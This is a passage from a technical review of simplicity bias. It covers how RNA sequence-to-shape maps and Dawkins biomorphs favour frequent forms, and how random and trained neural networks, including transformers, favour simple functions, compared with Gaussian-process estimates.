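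Their explanation is that many different shapes are good enough, because a molecule may need only certain broad features. It also needs particular bases in particular places, so only some sequences with a suitable shape will work. On this view, selection mostly chooses among sequences within a neutral set and has less influence on which neutral set they come from.

In an old objection to evolution, the biologist Frank Salisbury argued that functional sequences are too rare among the vast number of possible ones for evolution to find them. The RNA results suggest that finding a suitable shape, at least, is not the difficulty.

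The argument might extend to the hammerhead ribozyme, an RNA molecule that cuts itself and occurs throughout the living world. It also emerged repeatedly in laboratory experiments that started from random strands and selected those able to cut themselves. Dingle and colleagues found that, for each of 13 natural hammerheads of length 55, about 10<sup>23.9</sup> sequences share its shape, close to the 10<sup>23.4</sup> that is typical for a random sequence. The hammerhead has three stacks, whereas the average possible shape of this length has about ten.

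They suggest that evolution repeatedly produces the hammerhead because it is easy to find, not because it is better than every other self-cutting molecule. Selection for self-cutting explains why such a molecule spreads, while the map from sequence to shape would explain why it has three stacks. This remains a hypothesis, since nobody knows how many self-cutting molecules have rarer shapes or how well they would work.

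Biologists have long disagreed about whether such biases matter. Wray, Hoekstra and colleagues, quoted in the 2015 study, said that a lack of evidence made it hard to judge the role of developmental bias, the tendency of some forms to arise more readily than others. Dingle and colleagues offer RNA as the missing evidence. Other critics dispute a related claim, that adaptation follows the most frequent kinds of mutation. They argue that the bias in mutation may be too small to overcome differences in fitness.

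The bias in the RNA map is much larger, and it can keep most shapes from ever appearing. That does not explain the pattern among shapes that do appear. Their frequencies among random sequences differ by only four or five orders of magnitude, and all of them arise often enough for selection to act on them. *Phenotype Bias Determines How Natural RNA Structures Occupy the Morphospace* still reports a close correlation between these shapes' frequencies among random sequences and in nature, although selection might be expected to reorder them.

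The correlation is compatible with a fair amount of selection because it compares the logarithms of frequencies. If selection made a shape three times as common as random sampling predicts, the shape would move only half a unit on a scale four or five units long. A correlation of about 0.9 is hard to reconcile with selection that regularly changes frequencies a thousandfold, but selection could still change them by a factor of two or three.

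Researchers also can't tell from the databases whether evolution has missed better shapes, because nobody knows the fitness of the shapes that aren't in them. In a simulation, researchers can set the fitness of every shape.

### The arrival of the frequent

Schaper and Louis used the Wright–Fisher model, a standard model of population genetics in which the population always has *N* members. To form the next generation, the computer draws *N* parents, each with probability proportional to its fitness, and can draw the same parent more than once. Each draw produces one copy of the parent's sequence, in which each of the *L* bases mutates with probability μ.

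Suppose every member has shape *q*. Let $\phi_{pq}$ be the probability that a mutation turns a sequence of shape *q* into one of shape *p*, averaged over the neutral set of *q*. Each generation brings about $NL\mu$ mutations, so on average $NL\mu\phi_{pq}$ new copies of *p* appear. The probability that *p* has still not appeared after *t* generations is about $e^{-NL\mu\phi_{pq}t}$. This falls to one half at the median discovery time,

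$$T_p = \frac{\ln 2}{N L \mu\, \phi_{pq}} .$$

The formula applies to a population with many different sequences. A large population searches more slowly if mutations are so rare that nearly all members share one sequence, because those members have the same neighbours. In both cases the discovery time is inversely proportional to $\phi_{pq}$.

If shapes were scattered at random among the sequences, $\phi_{pq}$ would be about equal to $F_p$, the share of all sequences that fold into *p*. In the actual RNA map the two are only roughly proportional, but a shape with a neutral set a thousand times larger than another's still tends to appear in about a thousandth of the time.

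Schaper and Louis tested this with a population of 100 sequences of length 20, starting from the third most common shape. The most common alternatives appeared within about 1,000 generations. After two billion generations, more than 42% of the shapes one mutation away from the starting neutral component had still not appeared. They estimated that finding all of them would take more than 10<sup>13</sup> generations.

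Their simulation with two fitter shapes, one common and one rare, used a population of 1,000 sequences of length 12. No single mutation led from one of the two fitter shapes to the other. A mutation had a 0.067 chance of producing the common shape and a 0.0015 chance of producing the rare one. Sequences with the common shape had a fitness advantage *s* of 0.002, which means they left 0.2% more offspring on average than those with the starting shape. Schaper and Louis varied the rare shape's advantage.

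A calculation shows how arrival can outweigh fitness here. A new mutant usually dies out by chance even if it is fitter. Martin, Schaper and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Poissonian Bursts in the Arrival of Phenotypic Variation*, give the standard formula for the probability that its descendants instead take over the whole population:

$$P_{\text{fix}} = \frac{1-e^{-2s}}{1-e^{-2Ns}} .$$

Assume a mutation rate of one in a million per base, and give the rare shape ten times the advantage of the common one.

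| | Common shape | Rare shape |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a mutation produces it | 0.067 | 0.0015 |
| New copies per generation | 0.00080 | 0.000018 |
| Fitness advantage *s* | 0.002 | 0.02 |
| Chance that one new copy takes over | 0.41% | 3.9% |
| Takeovers per generation | 3.3 × 10<sup>−6</sup> | 7.1 × 10<sup>−7</sup> |

Each copy of the rare shape is nearly ten times as likely to take over, but the common shape arrives about 45 times as often, so it takes over first in about 82% of cases. The rare shape would need an advantage of about 0.1, fifty times that of the common shape, to have an even chance of taking over first.

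In the simulations too, the common shape was much more likely to take over, which Schaper and Louis call the arrival of the frequent. Fitness had almost no influence on whether the rare shape ever appeared, because selection can't favour a shape before it exists. Higher mutation rates made the population more likely to find the rare shape in time.

If the two shapes had the same advantage, $P_{\text{fix}}$ would be the same for both and would cancel, leaving odds of about 45 to 1. This case most resembles a choice among functions that fit the training data equally well, because selection favors neither shape and the odds depend only on the rate at which each one arises. That rate is $\phi_{pq}$, which depends on where the population starts. Random sampling measures a different quantity, $F_p$.

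### Neighbours and bursts

The difference between $\phi_{pq}$ and $F_p$ can be large. In the length-20 simulations, 2,580 of the 11,219 shapes were more than one mutation away from the starting shape, and some of these have large neutral sets. Schaper and Louis's plot of discovery time against $F_p$ instead of $\phi_{pq}$ shows that many shapes did not appear even though others with similar or much smaller neutral sets did. Four very common shapes more than one mutation away did eventually appear, at about the time double mutations became likely. Even among shapes with nearly the same $\phi_{pq}$, discovery times varied about tenfold.

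This scatter arises because similar sequences tend to have similar neighbours. The sequences that can produce a given shape with one mutation are clustered in some parts of a neutral set and absent from others, so a population may have to drift a long way before it can produce that shape. These local effects may partly average out in the RNA database, which combines molecules with many different histories, but they do not average out in a single population. $F_p$ is therefore a less reliable predictor of the shapes a single population will find.

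Clustering also changes when new shapes arrive. Martin, Schaper and their colleagues call a sequence a portal to a shape if a single mutation can produce that shape from it. While nearly the whole population sits on a portal, it produces the new shape again and again, and once it drifts away it stops. The expected number of copies of one particular mutant during such a burst is

$$M = \frac{N}{3L\rho},$$

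where ρ is the fraction of mutations that leave the shape unchanged. This came to about 78 in one of their examples, with 1,000 sequences of length 12.

A burst gives even a slightly fitter shape many chances to take over. The probability that it does so during a burst is roughly $P_{\text{fix}}M/(1+P_{\text{fix}}M)$. With $M = 78$ copies, this is 24% for a fitness advantage of 0.002 and 75% for an advantage of 0.02. A tenfold larger advantage therefore makes takeover only about three times as likely, and finding a portal matters more.

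In simulations with a single fitter shape, raising its advantage about a hundredfold shortened the average time until it took over by a factor of only 2.6. In a model where new copies of the shape arrived at a steady average rate, the same increase shortened the time by a factor of 62. Bursts of arrivals were strongest in large populations with low mutation rates. More frequent mutation spreads a population over many sequences, which makes the arrivals more even.

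The outcome also depends on the rule for choosing among improvements. Srivastava and colleagues define the reachability of a sequence as the probability that an adaptive walk, which moves to a fitter neighbour at each step, reaches it from specified starting conditions. In their example, two walks start from the same sequence. One always moves to the fittest neighbour and ends on one peak, while the other picks at random among all fitter neighbours and may end on a different peak. Neutral set sizes alone can't predict this difference, because both walks take place on the same map.

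### Biomorphs and the growth of organisms

RNA folding is a physical process in a single molecule, whereas a whole organism gets its shape through development, the growth that turns an egg or seed into an adult. Martin, Camargo and Louis (2024), in *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection*, studied a simple model of development that Richard Dawkins introduced in *The Blind Watchmaker*. Its organisms, called biomorphs, are branching line drawings, each defined by nine whole-number "genes". Eight set the directions and lengths of the lines, and the ninth sets the number of rounds of branching. Dawkins bred them by picking offspring by eye, to show the power of selection.

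Martin, Camargo and Louis drew all 46,118,408 biomorphs within a limited range of gene values and reduced each drawing to a grid of 30 by 30 pixels. This gave about 9.8 million distinct shapes. Some came from 100,000 or more gene settings, while about nine million came from two each. The common shapes were simple, as the simplicity-bias bound predicts.

The bias towards simple shapes arises partly because, when branching stops early, the drawing does not use all the lines that the first eight genes define, so some genes can vary without changing it. There must be another cause too, because a weaker bias remained when the ninth gene was fixed.

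A population of 2,000 biomorphs then evolved for 100,000 generations with every shape equally fit. A common shape appeared about seven times per generation, an intermediate one once every 28 generations, and a rare one twice in the whole run. Overall, the number of times a shape appeared closely followed its share of all gene settings. The mutation rate was high, nearly one mutation per offspring, which let the population wander widely through the gene settings.

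The arrival of the frequent appeared again when selection was included. A population of 500 could evolve towards a common shape or a fitter, rarer one, and the rarer shape seldom took over first at any of the fitness values that Martin, Camargo and Louis tried. The common shape was about 16 times as frequent as the rare one among all gene settings, but mutation from the population's starting point produced it about 51 times as often. Random sampling therefore correctly identified the likelier outcome but underestimated how much likelier it was.

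The biomorphs also show the limits of such predictions. From one starting shape, single mutations could reach only 0.003% of the other shapes. Most of the elaborate figures in Dawkins's book probably come from only about two gene settings each, so sampling gives no reason to expect one of them rather than another. The bias helps distinguish common shapes from rare ones, but it is little help in predicting which of millions of equally rare shapes will appear.

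Evidence from real organisms is much less direct. Martin, Camargo and Louis cite a study of flowering plants in which most evolutionary changes in leaf shape were towards simpler forms. They also cite experiments on mouse teeth suggesting that mutations simplify teeth more often than they make them more complex, because added complexity requires coordinated changes in several developmental pathways. Both findings fit a bias towards simplicity, but researchers can't test for it as they did with RNA, because they can't yet compute which leaf or tooth a random genome would produce.

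## Untrained networks: which functions random weights produce

Researchers check whether a given network is biased by counting how often random weights produce each function, because the bound from algorithmic information theory does not show that it is. For a very small network, they can calculate the prior $P(f)$, the probability that random weights produce the function $f$, exactly by hand.

### One unit with two inputs

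Take a single unit with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1. It has one weight per input and no offset. It outputs 1 if $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ is above zero and 0 otherwise. The two weights come from a distribution that is the same in every direction, such as independent bell curves of equal width centered on zero.

The input 00 always gives 0. The outputs for 10, 01 and 11 depend on the signs of $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_1 + w_2$. The three lines where these quantities equal zero divide the $(w_1, w_2)$ plane into six sectors, and each sector produces one function. Every direction of the weight vector is equally likely, so a function's probability is its sector's share of the full circle.

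| Weights | Outputs for 00, 01, 10, 11 | Function | Inputs mapped to 1 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both negative | 0000 | always 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| $w_1$ positive, $w_2$ negative, sum negative | 0010 | $x_1$ and not $x_2$ | 1 | 1/8 |
| $w_1$ negative, $w_2$ positive, sum negative | 0100 | $x_2$ and not $x_1$ | 1 | 1/8 |
| $w_1$ positive, $w_2$ negative, sum positive | 0011 | $x_1$ | 2 | 1/8 |
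| $w_1$ negative, $w_2$ positive, sum positive | 0101 | $x_2$ | 2 | 1/8 |
| Both positive | 0111 | $x_1$ or $x_2$ | 3 | 1/4 |

The unit can compute six of the 16 functions of two binary inputs, and the other ten have probability zero. With random weights, the number of input combinations mapped to 1 is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or 3.

In *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019) proved that, for any *n*, the number of input patterns that a unit with *n* inputs and no offset maps to 1 takes each value from 0 to 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 with probability 2<sup>−*n*</sup>. The weights need not be normally distributed, as long as reversing the sign of any weight leaves their distribution unchanged.

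The proof draws the sizes of the weights first, then their signs. If the sizes are 3 and 1, the sign patterns (+,+), (+,−), (−,+) and (−,−) give counts of 3, 2, 1 and 0. For almost any sizes, the 2<sup>*n*</sup> sign patterns all give different counts, and because the patterns are equally likely, the counts are too.

This creates a bias because few functions have extreme counts. With seven input bits, each count has probability 1/128. The function that always gives 0 therefore has probability 1/128, while seven functions share that probability for a count of 1, and far more share it for counts near the middle. A quarter of random units map fewer than 32 of the 128 possible inputs to 1, but only about two in a billion of all 128-bit strings have so few 1s.

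Lopsidedness is a crude measure of simplicity, since the string 010101… is very simple but has as many 0s as 1s. The bias toward simplicity also appears among functions with the same number of 1s. Of those with exactly 64, the seven most probable each copy one of the seven inputs. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues suggest that complex functions generally put more conditions on the weights, and that each condition shrinks the region of weight space where the unit computes the function.

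### Counting functions in a larger network

Valle Pérez and colleagues counted how often random weights produced each function in their seven-input ReLU network. They drew ten billion weight settings from one distribution and ten million from each of several others. The network can compute almost all of the 2<sup>128</sup> possible functions. If these were equally likely, ten billion draws would almost certainly not produce the same function twice, but some functions came up repeatedly.

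When they ranked the functions from most to least frequent, the probability of the function at rank *r* closely followed

$$P(r) = \frac{1}{r \ln N_O},$$

where $N_O = 2^{128}$ is the number of functions and $\ln N_O$ is about 89. The top function therefore has a probability of about 1%, and the tenth about 0.1%. The formula has no adjustable constants. If it holds all the way down the ranking, the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude. Most of this range is extrapolation, since ten billion draws can cover only about ten orders.

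Under the same formula, the 2<sup>64</sup> most probable functions account for half of the total probability. They are a minute fraction of all the functions, but there are about 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> of them, so random draws can be strongly biased without repeatedly returning the same few.

The frequent functions were the simple ones by all three measures of complexity: Lempel–Ziv compression, the length of the shortest logical expression the researchers found for a function, and how easily the function's output changes when one input changes.

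An image dataset has far too many possible sets of yes-or-no labels to count how often random networks produce each one, so Valle Pérez and colleagues approximated the probabilities with a Gaussian process. In a very wide random network, the raw outputs for any fixed list of inputs follow a joint bell curve, which gives the probability of each set of labels. For ten handwritten digits, where counting is still possible, the Gaussian process probabilities agreed very closely with the frequencies in ten million random networks.

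They then drew 250 random weight settings for a convolutional network, a type that scans an image with small filters, and used each to label 1,000 photographs. The more probable a set of labels was, the fewer of the images lay close to a boundary where the network's answer would change. This extends the result to a more realistic network, but with a rougher measure of complexity and only 250 draws.

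In ReLU networks, the first hidden layers make complex functions more common, because they let the network compute functions that a single unit can't. Once the network can compute nearly every function, further layers shift the distribution back towards simple ones. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues proved a version of this for infinitely wide networks without offsets, where an extra ReLU layer never makes the functions less lopsided on average and usually makes them more so. With enough layers, nearly every random network gives the same answer to every input.

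They also found one exception to the bias. If each input bit is −1 or 1 instead of 0 or 1, a single unit without an offset maps exactly half of the inputs to 1, because opposite inputs always get opposite outputs. Adding an offset or more layers restores the bias.

### Why random networks ignore small changes

De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2018) explain the bias in wide ReLU networks with a separate argument that doesn't use program lengths. In *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions*, they considered networks that sort strings of *n* bits into two classes by the sign of a score, and proved that a typical random network gives the same output when many of the bits change.

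If we again treat the network as a Gaussian process, the correlation between the scores of two strings depends only on the fraction of bits on which they agree. Flipping one of the *n* bits changes the score by a random amount whose variance is at most 4/*n* times that of the score itself, so long strings that differ in one bit have almost the same score. If successive changes were independent, it would take at least *n*/4 flips for their sum to be as large as a typical score and able to reverse its sign.

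This is only a heuristic argument, but De Palma and colleagues also proved that the average number of random flips needed grows in proportion to *n*, and their simulations put it at about *n*/3. An adversary who chose the bits could manage with far fewer. The nearest string with a different answer is on average at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{n}{2\pi \ln n}}$$

bits away. For strings of 1,000 bits, this is about five chosen flips, compared with about 330 random ones. For a classifier picked uniformly from all possible ones, the corresponding numbers are one and two.

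An insensitive classifier is simple, but the converse does not always hold. The parity function, which reports whether the number of 1s is even or odd, has a very short description, yet flipping any one bit changes its output. De Palma and colleagues point out that the probability of random weights producing it must therefore be exponentially small in *n*. Parity is one of the simple but rare outcomes that the bound allows, like the symmetric RNA shape that few sequences fold into.

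### Activations, depth and the size of the weights

RNA's folding rules come from chemistry, but engineers choose a network's design, and that choice can change which functions random weights produce. Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, tested how much the design matters. They took networks with random weights and two inputs, and plotted each network's output over a square grid as a greyscale picture. More complex functions give pictures with more fine detail. They measured complexity mainly by the average frequency of the waves that add up to the picture, and compressibility gave closely correlated results.

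Nearly all random ReLU networks produced simple pictures, however deep they were and however large their weights. The pictures became much more complex with depth and weight size when the activation function (the fixed function that a unit applies to its sum) was instead a sine wave or tanh, an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1.

Weight size affects ReLU and tanh networks differently. Doubling a ReLU's input doubles its output, so larger weights mostly stretch the function without changing its shape. In a tanh unit, the same change can move the input from the nearly straight middle of the curve to the flat ends.

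Other parts of the design matter as well:

| Design choice | Effect on the complexity of random functions | Explanation or link to earlier work |
|---|---|---|
| More units per layer | None | The units' contributions average out |
| Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output | Much lower, at any depth | Signals can bypass the nonlinear steps |
| Layer normalisation, which rescales the values inside a layer to a standard spread | Lower, and no longer dependent on weight size | Rescaling cancels the effect of larger weights |
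| Gating, which multiplies one signal by another | Higher, especially with depth and large weights | Earlier work linked such products to learning high frequencies |

Teney and colleagues built a network with no preference for any frequency, by making its weights the strengths of the waves that add up to its function. With random weights, it produces functions that look like white noise. Gradient descent can train it, but they found it practically useless. They suggest that ReLUs, residual connections and layer normalisation became popular because engineers kept the designs that worked on real data. If so, engineers have selected the map from weights to functions, even where nothing selects among the functions that fit a particular training set.

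In their study of an inbuilt Occam's razor, Mingard, Rees and colleagues deliberately weakened the simplicity bias of a tanh network by giving it larger random weights. The network had seven yes-or-no inputs and ten layers, and they varied the standard deviation of the weights from 1 to 8, in scaled units. Large weights put a deep tanh network into the chaotic regime, where nearly identical inputs grow further apart with each layer. A ReLU network's prior barely changed over the same range.

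At scale 8, where most random functions were complex, the simplest ones were still about 10<sup>25</sup> times as probable as the average function. But the average probability is 2<sup>−128</sup>, so each of these simplest functions had a probability of about 3 × 10<sup>−14</sup> and would almost never appear in the 100 million draws. At scale 1, where the prior resembled that of a ReLU network, simple and complex functions appeared about equally often.

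The difference persisted after training. When both networks were trained on 64 of the 128 inputs and the target function was simple, the chaotic network made many more mistakes on the other 64. It typically learned a function more complex than the target, while the network at scale 1 most often learned a simpler one. Both did badly on very complex targets. On handwritten digits and small colour photographs, error also rose with weight scale and depth.

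These comparisons don't isolate the prior, because the weight scale also determines where training starts. Teney and colleagues came closer. They kept the initial weights unchanged and multiplied each unit's sum by a constant before the activation function. In one test, each image showed a handwritten digit beside a band of colour, and a network could fit the training data using either one. Networks that computed simple functions with random weights relied on the colour. Raising the constant in tanh, sine and similar networks shifted them towards the digit, but raising it too far made accuracy fall again.

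A bias towards simplicity can also hurt generalisation. In another test, the networks had to add whole numbers and judge the remainder after division by 10, 7 or 4. The ReLU network fitted the training data in all three versions but generalised only for 10, where the answer changes least often as the sum grows. Some networks with other activation functions learned all three when the constant was high enough.

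### Transformers

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, use layer normalisation and residual connections, which favour simplicity. They also use attention, which combines information from different positions in a text by taking weighted averages. Attention multiplies signals, which favours complexity.

*Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues, 2022) measured the sensitivity of random transformers, which is the chance that flipping one random bit of a random input string changes the output. A function picked uniformly from all possible functions would have a sensitivity of about 1/2. With weights drawn uniformly between −10 and 10, transformers mostly had far lower sensitivity than that, and much lower sensitivity than LSTMs, an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time. With the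 much smaller starting weights that engineers normally use, both designs had low sensitivity and the gap between them narrowed.

Teney and colleagues gave untrained copies of the language model GPT-2 one random token (a word or piece of a word) and had each generate 100 more, always choosing the highest-scoring one. The resulting sequences were fairly compressible. Replacing the usual activation function with ReLU made the sequences simpler, while tanh or sine made them more complex, much as in the small networks.

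Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, proved that once the input is long enough, a transformer with random weights almost surely has many input strings for which flipping any single bit leaves the output unchanged. Parity has no such strings, because flipping any bit changes it, so a random transformer has probability zero of computing parity correctly for all input lengths.

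The same is true of the function that copies the first bit, since flipping that bit always changes the output. This function is very simple, and for a single unit, the functions that copy one bit were the most probable of those that output 0 and 1 equally often. By contrast, the majority function, which reports whether there are more 1s than 0s, has exponentially many input strings for which flipping any single bit leaves the output unchanged. The theorem does not rule out a positive probability for this function, and Kövér and colleagues conjecture that it has one.

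The theorem guarantees at least about $N^{(D-1)/2L\,-\,5}$ such strings of length *N*, where *D* is the width of the transformer and *L* its number of layers. With a width of 768 and 12 layers, this is about $N^{27}$, which exceeds the total number of strings until *N* passes about 200, so the theorem can apply only to strings longer than that. The theorem also assumes that layer normalisation omits the small constant that engineers add to avoid dividing by zero. Kövér and colleagues proved that when this term is included, only a constant function can keep a fixed margin of confidence at every length. Theorems about unlimited lengths therefore give only a rough guide to the prior of a practical transformer on inputs of ordinary size.

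### Choosing a distribution for the weights

There are finitely many RNA sequences of a given length, so it is natural to count each one once. Weights are continuous and unbounded, so no distribution spreads probability evenly over all of them. Even within a limited region, what counts as "evenly" depends on how the network represents its weights, as Teney and colleagues illustrate with points in a plane. If we pick a point in a disc by drawing its two coordinates evenly, it lands within half the radius a quarter of the time, but if we draw its angle and its distance from the centre evenly, it does so half the time. A prior over functions therefore always depends on both the network and the distribution of its weights.

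For ReLU networks, the distribution from which the random weights are drawn often makes little difference. Valle Pérez and colleagues got nearly the same ranking curve from bell curves and uniform distributions of several widths, and Teney and colleagues reported similar findings for bell-shaped, ball-shaped and long-tailed distributions. In a ReLU network without offsets, multiplying all the weights by the same positive number does not change any yes-or-no answer.

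Mingard, Skalse and colleagues found that offsets that are large relative to the weights outweigh the inputs, so that "always 0" and "always 1" each approach a probability of one half. *Neural Redshift* lists the size of the offsets as having no impact. The findings may differ because *Neural Redshift* measured pictures of the raw output. Adding a constant to that output makes the whole picture brighter or darker without adding detail, but it can change a yes-or-no answer, which depends on which side of zero the output falls.

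The probabilities of individual functions can also change while the overall curve stays similar. In the two-input unit, suppose $w_1$ is always larger in size than $w_2$. Each count still has probability 1/4, as the theorem requires, but the probability of copying $x_1$ rises from 1/8 to 1/4 and the probability of copying $x_2$ falls to zero. With seven inputs, Mingard, Skalse and colleagues found almost identical ranking curves for bell-shaped and uniform weights, but among functions with the same count, uniform weights favored simple functions less strongly.

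These differences matter for predicting training, because $P_B(f|S)$ depends on the ratios between the priors of individual functions. When Valle Pérez and colleagues compared their Gaussian process with trained networks, the match was significantly worse with a standard deviation of 1 for weights and offsets than with 10. Measuring the weights of trained networks didn't reveal the right choice either. The measured variances were about a tenth of those they had used, and with the measured values, their upper bound on the error on new data rose above 50%, which is no better than chance.

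## Trained networks compared with the predictions of random sampling

Small image classifiers mostly learn the functions that random sampling of weights would predict. Mingard and colleagues showed this by training each network many thousands of times and comparing how often it learned each function with that function's posterior probability under random sampling, $P_B(f|S)$. The agreement broke down when they replaced a fifth of the training labels with random ones, even though the networks still fitted their training set perfectly.

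### Estimating the two probabilities

Each task was turned into a yes-or-no question. For Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, the network had to separate T-shirts, shirts, pullovers, coats and bags from trousers, dresses and footwear. A function was defined as the network's string of answers to 50 or 100 test inputs. Networks that never fitted the training set were left out of the count of how often each function appeared.

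They couldn't estimate $P_B$ by drawing weights directly, because random weights would practically never classify 10,000 images correctly. Like Valle Pérez and colleagues, they used a Gaussian process instead. The outputs of a very wide random network follow a bell curve because each is a sum of contributions from many units, like the total of many dice rolls. The outputs for two similar images tend to rise and fall together, because the same weights produce both. At infinite width, the outputs follow a joint bell curve exactly, and a formula gives the covariance of each pair, so they didn't need to draw any weights.

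The training data narrow this curve. Let $y$ list the correct training labels, written as −1 and 1. Let $K_{SS}$ hold the covariances within the training set, $K_{EE}$ those within the test set, and $K_{ES}$ and $K_{SE}$ those between the two. Given the training labels, the test outputs follow a bell curve with mean and covariance

$$\mu = K_{ES}(K_{SS}+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}y, \qquad \Sigma = K_{EE}-K_{ES}(K_{SS}+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}K_{SE}.$$

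Here $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\sigma^2$ lets the training outputs differ slightly from −1 or 1. Mingard and colleagues set $\sigma^2$ to 0.002, drew test outputs from this curve, kept only the signs, and counted the resulting strings.

The formula above treats the training outputs as −1 or 1, but the definition of $P_B$ requires only the correct sign, so the formula estimates a slightly different quantity. Mingard and colleagues expect the difference to be small. For example, a training image and a test image might have outputs that both have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. If we ignore $\sigma^2$ and the training output is 1, the test output has a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.44, so it is positive with a probability of 98%. If we know only that the training output is positive, the probability is 86%. The formula suits networks trained with squared-error loss, which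 pulls their outputs towards −1 and 1.

For networks trained with cross-entropy loss, the researchers conditioned only on the signs of the outputs. This case has no exact formula, so they used expectation propagation, which approximates the posterior with a bell curve. It estimates the relative probabilities of functions fairly well but tends to underestimate their absolute probabilities. To correct for this, they multiplied the probabilities by a constant, which was 3.59 for the handwritten digits but 115,000 for a network trained on film reviews. The squared-error results are stronger evidence because they don't depend on this approximation and correction.

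They also chose to draw the random weights from the distribution used to start training, except that they gave a small random spread to the offsets, which started at zero when the fully connected networks were trained.

### Handwritten digits

The main experiment used a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units, squared-error loss and the odd-or-even digit task. Mingard and colleagues trained a million networks and drew a million functions from the Gaussian process. About 10<sup>30</sup> functions fit the training data, but the same few tens of them held 90% of the probability under both training and sampling.

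The two samples had 913 functions in common, which accounted for 97.70% of the training probability $P_{\text{SGD}}$ and 99.96% of $P_B$. The two probabilities of a function were typically within a factor of ten of each other, a small difference given that the average function has a probability of 10<sup>−30</sup>. The trained networks misclassified 1.88% of the test images on average, and the sampled functions 1.61%.

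### Why a few good functions outweigh so many bad ones

A set of 100 test images can be labeled without error in only one way, but with exactly 50 errors in about 10<sup>29</sup> ways. If all the functions that fit the training data were equally probable, networks would misclassify about half of the test images. Functions with few errors can account for most of the probability only if each is vastly more probable than each function with many errors.

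The table shows how this works if every image has the same 1.61% chance of being misclassified, independently of the others.

| Errors in 100 images | Number of functions | Probability of each | Probability of all together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 20% |
| 1 | 100 | 0.0032 | 32% |
| 2 | 4,950 | 0.000053 | 26% |
| 5 | 75 million | 2.3 × 10<sup>−10</sup> | 1.7% |
| 10 | 1.7 × 10<sup>13</sup> | 2.7 × 10<sup>−19</sup> | 0.0005% |
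| 50 | 10<sup>29</sup> | 10<sup>−90</sup> | 10<sup>−59</sup>% |

Each additional error makes a function about 61 times less probable. At first, the number of functions with that many errors grows about as fast as the probability of each one falls, but beyond a few errors it grows more slowly.

In the actual experiment, errors on different images were nearly independent, but some were many orders of magnitude more likely than others. A few hard images accounted for most of the errors, and the most probable function got one image wrong. If we know how often each image is misclassified, we can calculate the probabilities of the common functions quite accurately by multiplication. Much of the agreement across the 913 functions therefore comes from the two methods misclassifying the same few images at similar rates, so the functions don't count as 913 separate confirmations.

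Random sampling predicted the trained networks better than the neural tangent kernel did, a theory of gradient descent in infinitely wide networks with infinitely small steps. The kernel's mean error was similar, at 1.69%, but the functions in ten million draws from it accounted for only 65.8% of the training probability. Mingard and colleagues suspect that the infinitely small steps are responsible for the gap. The gap also makes it less likely that random sampling and training agreed so well simply because some digits are badly written, which might make any two good classifiers agree.

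### Other data, networks and optimisers

The next table compares experiments that used squared-error loss. In the film-review task, an LSTM classified reviews from IMDb as positive or negative. The radar task was to recognise signals that showed structure in the upper atmosphere. "Shared functions" are those that appeared in both samples.

| Task and network | Mean error, trained | Mean error, sampled | Shared functions' part of training probability | Shared functions' part of $P_B$ |
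|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 1.88% | 1.61% | 97.70% | 99.96% |
| Film reviews, LSTM | 5.22% | 5.04% | 77.0% | 54.1% |
| Radar signals, fully connected | 4.59% | 5.41% | 99.8% | 43.1% |
| Digits with 20% random labels, fully connected | 13.4% | 5.80% | 24.3% | 99.3% |

The lower overlap for film reviews is hard to interpret because the samples contained only 2,200 trained networks and 26,000 draws, so a function could easily be missing from one of them by chance. For a convolutional network on the clothing pictures, training and sampling both produced the same function more than 99% of the time. This is excellent agreement, but it leaves less than 1% of the results for comparing any other functions.

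More training data brought the two probabilities closer together. With 1,000 digits instead of 10,000, only about 40% of training runs with Adagrad, a variant of SGD, produced a function that was also drawn from the Gaussian process. Larger training sets concentrated the probability on fewer functions, which made fewer errors.

The error also depended on the optimiser. With cross-entropy loss and batches of 128 images, mean errors on the digits were 1.02% for RMSprop, 1.23% for Adadelta, 2.20% for Adam and 2.63% for Adagrad. Function probabilities correlated well with $P_B$ for all four, but $P_B$ doesn't depend on the optimiser, so it can't predict which one will do best. Batch size also affected the error. Adam's rose from 1.13% with batches of 32 to 2.67% with batches of 512, and quadrupling the step size reduced it to 2.14%. With squared-error loss, larger batches reduced the error instead.

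### When a fifth of the labels are random

For the last row of the table, Mingard and colleagues replaced 20% of the training labels with random ones and again trained each network until it reproduced every label. Without random labels, the trained networks had a mean error of 2.64% on the same 50 test images, the sampled functions had a mean error of 3.22%, and training reached essentially every function that sampling produced. With the random labels, the trained networks made more than twice as many errors as the sampled functions. Training still reached nearly all the functions with a high $P_B$, but about three quarters of the training runs ended at a function that never appeared in the Gaussian process sample.

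Their explanation is that random labels weaken the bias. They calculated that, as the number of test errors rises, $P_B$ falls less steeply when more of the labels are random. If one function occupies a vastly larger region of weight space than another, training will probably reach it more often whatever the optimiser's details, but those details can decide the outcome when the regions are closer in size. The poor match with 1,000 training images also fits this explanation, because the bias was weaker there too.

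Weaker bias can explain why training and sampling match poorly, but not why training favours functions with more errors. If both drew from the same broad distribution, their mean errors would be equal, and the shared functions would account for a small part of both probabilities. In the experiment, the shared functions account for nearly all of $P_B$. The cause could be SGD itself or the infinite-width approximation. The stopping rule may also contribute, since training stops as soon as every sign is right, while the Gaussian process requires outputs close to −1 or 1. The experiment doesn't separate these possibilities.

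A modest preference would be enough. If we again assume that errors are independent and equally likely on every image, a particular function with seven errors in 50 images is only about nine times as probable at an error rate of 13.4% as at 5.80%. But there are about 100 million such functions, so a factor of nine for each one changes their total probability a great deal. Agreement to within a factor of ten is therefore much less reassuring when the probability is spread over millions of functions than when a few dominate.

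### The appeal to RNA

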